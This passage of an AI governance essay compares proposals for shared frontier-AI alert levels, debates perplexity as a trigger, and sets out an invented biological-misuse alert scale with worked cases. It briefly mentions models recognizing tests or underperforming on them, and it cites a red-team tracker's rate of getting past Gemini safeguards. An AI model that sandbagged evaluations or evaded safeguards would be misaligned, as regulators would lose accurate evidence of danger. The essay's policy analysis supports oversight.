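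| The source is also the main responder | Partly, if a law sets the response | A national law doesn't bind foreign competitors |
| Progress can jump | Partly, through tests during training and larger buffers | Some jumps will exceed any affordable buffer |
| Models can recognize tests or underperform | Only a little, by not relying on one low score | Better tests require research |
| Capabilities spread and persist | No, although defences can reduce the harm | Nobody can recall published weights |
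| No catastrophes to check alerts against | No, although forecasters can score nearer events | The step from capability to catastrophe stays untested |

The first four differences mostly concern institutions, and other fields have dealt with similar ones. The last three are properties of the technology and of rare disasters, so designers of a better alert scale could acknowledge them but not remove them. Jumps in capability fall between these two groups, because a developer can get more lead time by testing more often or acting earlier, but this also produces more false alarms.

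The missing track record also makes the other problems harder to fix. If forecasters could count catastrophes as they count tornadoes, they could work out how large a buffer should be and how much weight to give a low test score. Without that record, an authority could show that it predicts test results well, but it could only argue that those results mean danger.

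## Proposals for shared AI alert levels, and one worked out

Because every developer writes its own levels, a government can't easily tell whether one company's "High" is more dangerous than another's upper threshold. A shared scale would solve that problem, and someone outside the companies could apply its triggers. Several organizations have proposed common levels or rules since 2025, but few of the proposals indicate how near a danger is.

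### What the existing proposals grade

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry and universities to discuss common risk tiers. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), defines a tier by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. In its example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. Each tier would have its own safeguards, fixed in advance.

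These tiers therefore grade certainty and severity together, like the Met Office's colours. The method needs numerical estimates, so the memo recommends it first for cyberattacks, where minor incidents will probably provide data before major ones occur. Where such estimates aren't possible, developers would compare a model with written scenarios of harm, and classify it by capabilities alone only as a last resort. They would first classify a model before pretraining, based on its expected capabilities. This classification could serve as a watch, although a tier indicates how likely a harm is, not how soon it might come.

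Under China's Emergency Response Law, officials already issue blue, yellow, orange or red alerts for natural disasters, accidents and disease outbreaks, according to how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. In February 2025 the government listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers to monitor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators require developers to have frontier safety frameworks, which would cover the first two of the law's four phases: prevention, and monitoring with early warning.

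China's official guidelines for AI emergencies also have four levels, but these grade the severity of incidents. The more general *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), has an appendix on grading AI risks. If regulators linked a developer's yellow line to one of the law's four colours, a test result could trigger duties for officials as well as for the company.

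An American proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author or organization, would have federal agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would be based on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The nuclear categories depend on how far the serious effects of an accident could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only near the building. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its level. The scale would grade severity, but it has no level for a danger that is approaching.

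Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It has no alert scale, but it proposes graded responses, starting with demands for information and further testing and ending, if necessary, with limits on computing power or stronger public control. Microsoft also wants governments and industry to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen whatever the new ability could be used to attack. People do the same kind of preparation during a watch, but Microsoft doesn't specify what should trigger it.

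American lawmakers have suggested who could declare a level. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them.

### Perplexity as a trigger

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This proposes a trigger, because a measurement would determine when work must stop. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what evidence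 would be enough to pass the check. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

The suggested reading is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Testers then give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss is

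loss = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>),

and perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup>. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's results. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

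Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. A computer can calculate it without human judges, and developers can forecast it before a large training run, so they could issue a watch for a model that doesn't exist yet. But it is hard to know which level is dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

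Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses in reply and raised three objections to a limit based on them. The first is that loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives his comparison with a general capability index:

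| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An alert set at a loss of 0.89 would have missed o3, the most capable of the four, and gone off for GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test text, and a company facing a limit would gain from a worse score. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

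Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among freely downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result holds elsewhere, two years under a cap would still yield roughly one year of normal progress. Ivanov doubts the result will transfer neatly, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into the other stages of training.

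Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI proposes using other tests too. The objections are weaker against using perplexity to trigger more testing. An unexpected fall in loss could lead evaluators to re-examine the data without changing the public alert level, as an automatic earthquake alarm does at a volcano observatory. A biological threshold would still need a test of biological assistance.

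### An illustrative scale for biological weapons

The scale below is an illustration with invented numbers. It covers one danger, a model that gives people with only basic training substantial help towards a biological weapon. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a suitable kind of test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the important steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. The threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points, and "interval" means the 95% confidence interval around the measured rise. The agency is a national regulator with its own testers.

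| Level | Trigger | Who declares it | Duties and deadlines | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | No alert in force | Nobody | The developer runs the trial on each major model and reports the result within 7 days | – |
| Watch | The interval reaches 20 points, or the agency sees at least a 10% chance that a planned model will cross within six months | Developer or agency, within 3 days | The developer keeps the weights private, releases the model only with filters, and completes a second trial of an existing model within 30 days. Health agencies and sellers of synthetic DNA update their plans within 60 days | It expires after six months unless the agency renews it with reasons, or earlier if the whole interval is below 20 |
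| Warning | The best estimate is 20 points or more | Agency, within 3 days | The developer limits access to vetted users at once, until the agency has tested its full safeguards. DNA sellers tighten their checks within 14 days | Further trials by different testers bring the whole interval below 20 |
| Emergency | People can use a model over the threshold without working safeguards, or police find an attempt to use one in an attack | Head of the agency, within 24 hours | The developer closes the gap or cuts off access within 24 hours, and hosting companies remove copies. Health agencies step up surveillance at once, and the government notifies other countries within 24 hours | Outside testers find the gap still closed after 30 days and police report no continuing attempt, or the agency replaces the emergency with permanent rules within 90 days |

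The monitoring, watch and warning levels are based on certainty, and the emergency level also takes severity into account. The developer can declare a watch and start the warning measures early, but only the agency can lower a level that is based on a test.

The interval serves as a buffer. A trial with 100 people in each group typically gives an interval of about 11 points on either side of the estimate, so even a measured rise of 10 points would trigger a watch. A developer that wanted to avoid unnecessary watches would have to pay for a larger trial.

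Safeguards determine how widely the developer may offer the model, but they don't lower a warning. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists the main options: filtering the training data, further training after pretraining, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. The agency would publish the state of the safeguards alongside the alert level.

It would also have to define a "working" safeguard. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports that each attempt to get biological weapons help from Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of getting past its safeguards. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 72% chance of at least one success. One success may yield very little, so the definition should cover repeated attempts and how quickly the developer detects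 and blocks the user.

Anthropic and OpenAI already protect their best models as if those models had crossed a similar threshold, so they might start at the warning level. The watch level would matter most for developers some months behind these two companies, including developers that publish their models' weights. A second scale could cover the upper threshold, where a model helps experts create new threats.

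### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days. In its trial, 30 of the 100 people with the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 with only the internet. The rise is 18 points, just under the 20-point threshold, and the interval runs from about 7 to 29. If the trial is the only evidence, the chance that the true rise is above 20 points is roughly 36%.

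Under this scale, the result triggers a watch, whereas a rule that considered only the score would let the company release the model without further safeguards. The company can keep its release date if its filters are ready, or wait up to 20 days longer for the second trial. Either way, it keeps the weights private, and the health agency hears about the model before the public can use it.

Suppose that in the second trial, also with 100 people in each group, 34 succeed with the model and 10 without. The agency combines the two trials so the company can't choose the more convenient result. The combined success rates are 32% and 11%, a rise of 21 points, so the watch becomes a warning. Much of the protection is already in place, so moving from 18 to 21 points changes less than it would under a single threshold.

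If 27 people had succeeded with the model and 15 without, the combined rise would have been 15 points, with an interval from about 7 to 23, so the watch would have continued. The scale is useful here because it turns a doubtful result into a few definite tasks, but those tasks can be expensive. To bring the top of that interval below 20, the testers would need about 500 people in each group, which might cost more than keeping the filters.

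### An open-weight model over the threshold

In the second invented case, a developer tests a model and finds that 20 of 100 people succeed with it and 12 of 100 succeed without it. The rise is 8 points, and the upper end of the confidence interval is only 18 points, so no alert is in force. The developer publishes the weights, and thousands of people download them. Three months later, outsiders have improved the model with further training. The agency tests the new version and finds that 40% of people succeed with it and 13% without it, a rise of 27 points.

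Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, so the agency goes straight to the emergency level. The developer takes down its download page, and hosting companies delete the copies they can find. This makes the model harder for newcomers to get but doesn't affect copies already on private computers. After the first day, the developer can do almost nothing useful except share its test data and keep a stronger successor private. Most of the public has nothing to do, and the agency should say so instead of inventing advice.

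DNA sellers and hospitals can still help, because their precautions work whichever model an attacker uses. But no test will ever show that all the copies are gone, so the emergency could last for years, as the polio emergency has. Under the 90-day limit, the agency must turn the temporary measures into permanent rules and then end the emergency, while its records continue to show that the model is over the threshold.

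The scale failed in this case before publication, when it treated an irreversible step like any other release. A better version would require testers to improve the model as far as they could before measuring it, and would allow publication only if the whole interval was below, say, 10 points. Under that rule, the weights would have stayed private after the first trial. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies gaps in current regulation, including the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release and of a power to stop dangerous development or use.

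### Objections to the scale

Fixed triggers may be wrong or soon out of date. Anthropic stopped listing controls for future levels partly because it found such lists too rigid, and a 20-point rise in a simulation may be a poor guide to real attacks. The agency could therefore raise a level on other evidence if it published its reasons, and could revise the numbers once a year, but it could not ignore a trigger that a model had already crossed. Some watches would be unnecessary, but they would do much less harm than a missed threshold. Errors are a more serious problem at the warning level, where one could keep a useful model from biologists for months.

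People might also start to ignore alerts if they are frequent. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, and if a quarter as many triggered watches in a year, the agency would issue about 20. The public stopped paying attention to colour-coded terrorism alerts after far fewer changes. But an AI watch would go to a few hundred organizations with specific tasks, and the agency could combine alerts for similar models. The agency should still explain each false alarm, since these can make people less likely to respond to later alerts.

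Secrecy is a harder problem. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, though he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic chose not to make public most of the important evidence in METR's November assessment. The conclusions were still published, and METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. An alert needs even less detail, because it only has to state the level, the duties and the deadlines. The test materials can stay with the agency.

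Attackers could learn something from the alert level alone. If the agency named an open-weight model in an emergency, they would also know which model to keep a copy of. The agency could tell DNA sellers and health agencies first and name the model publicly a few days later, just as security researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. But the name would not stay secret for long, because hosting companies would have to know which model to remove, and people would notice it was gone.

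Finally, a national agency can't give orders to developers abroad, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. The agency could still test a foreign model once it was public, and its instructions to domestic DNA sellers and hospitals would apply wherever the model came from. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on compatible categories for incidents, name national contacts and rehearse their response to a severe incident. China's alert system and the yellow lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory could make such an agreement easier. The agreement would give other countries more notice, but the scale has no action that would stop a government outside the agreement from letting a developer publish dangerous weights, or stop a DNA seller there from skipping the checks.
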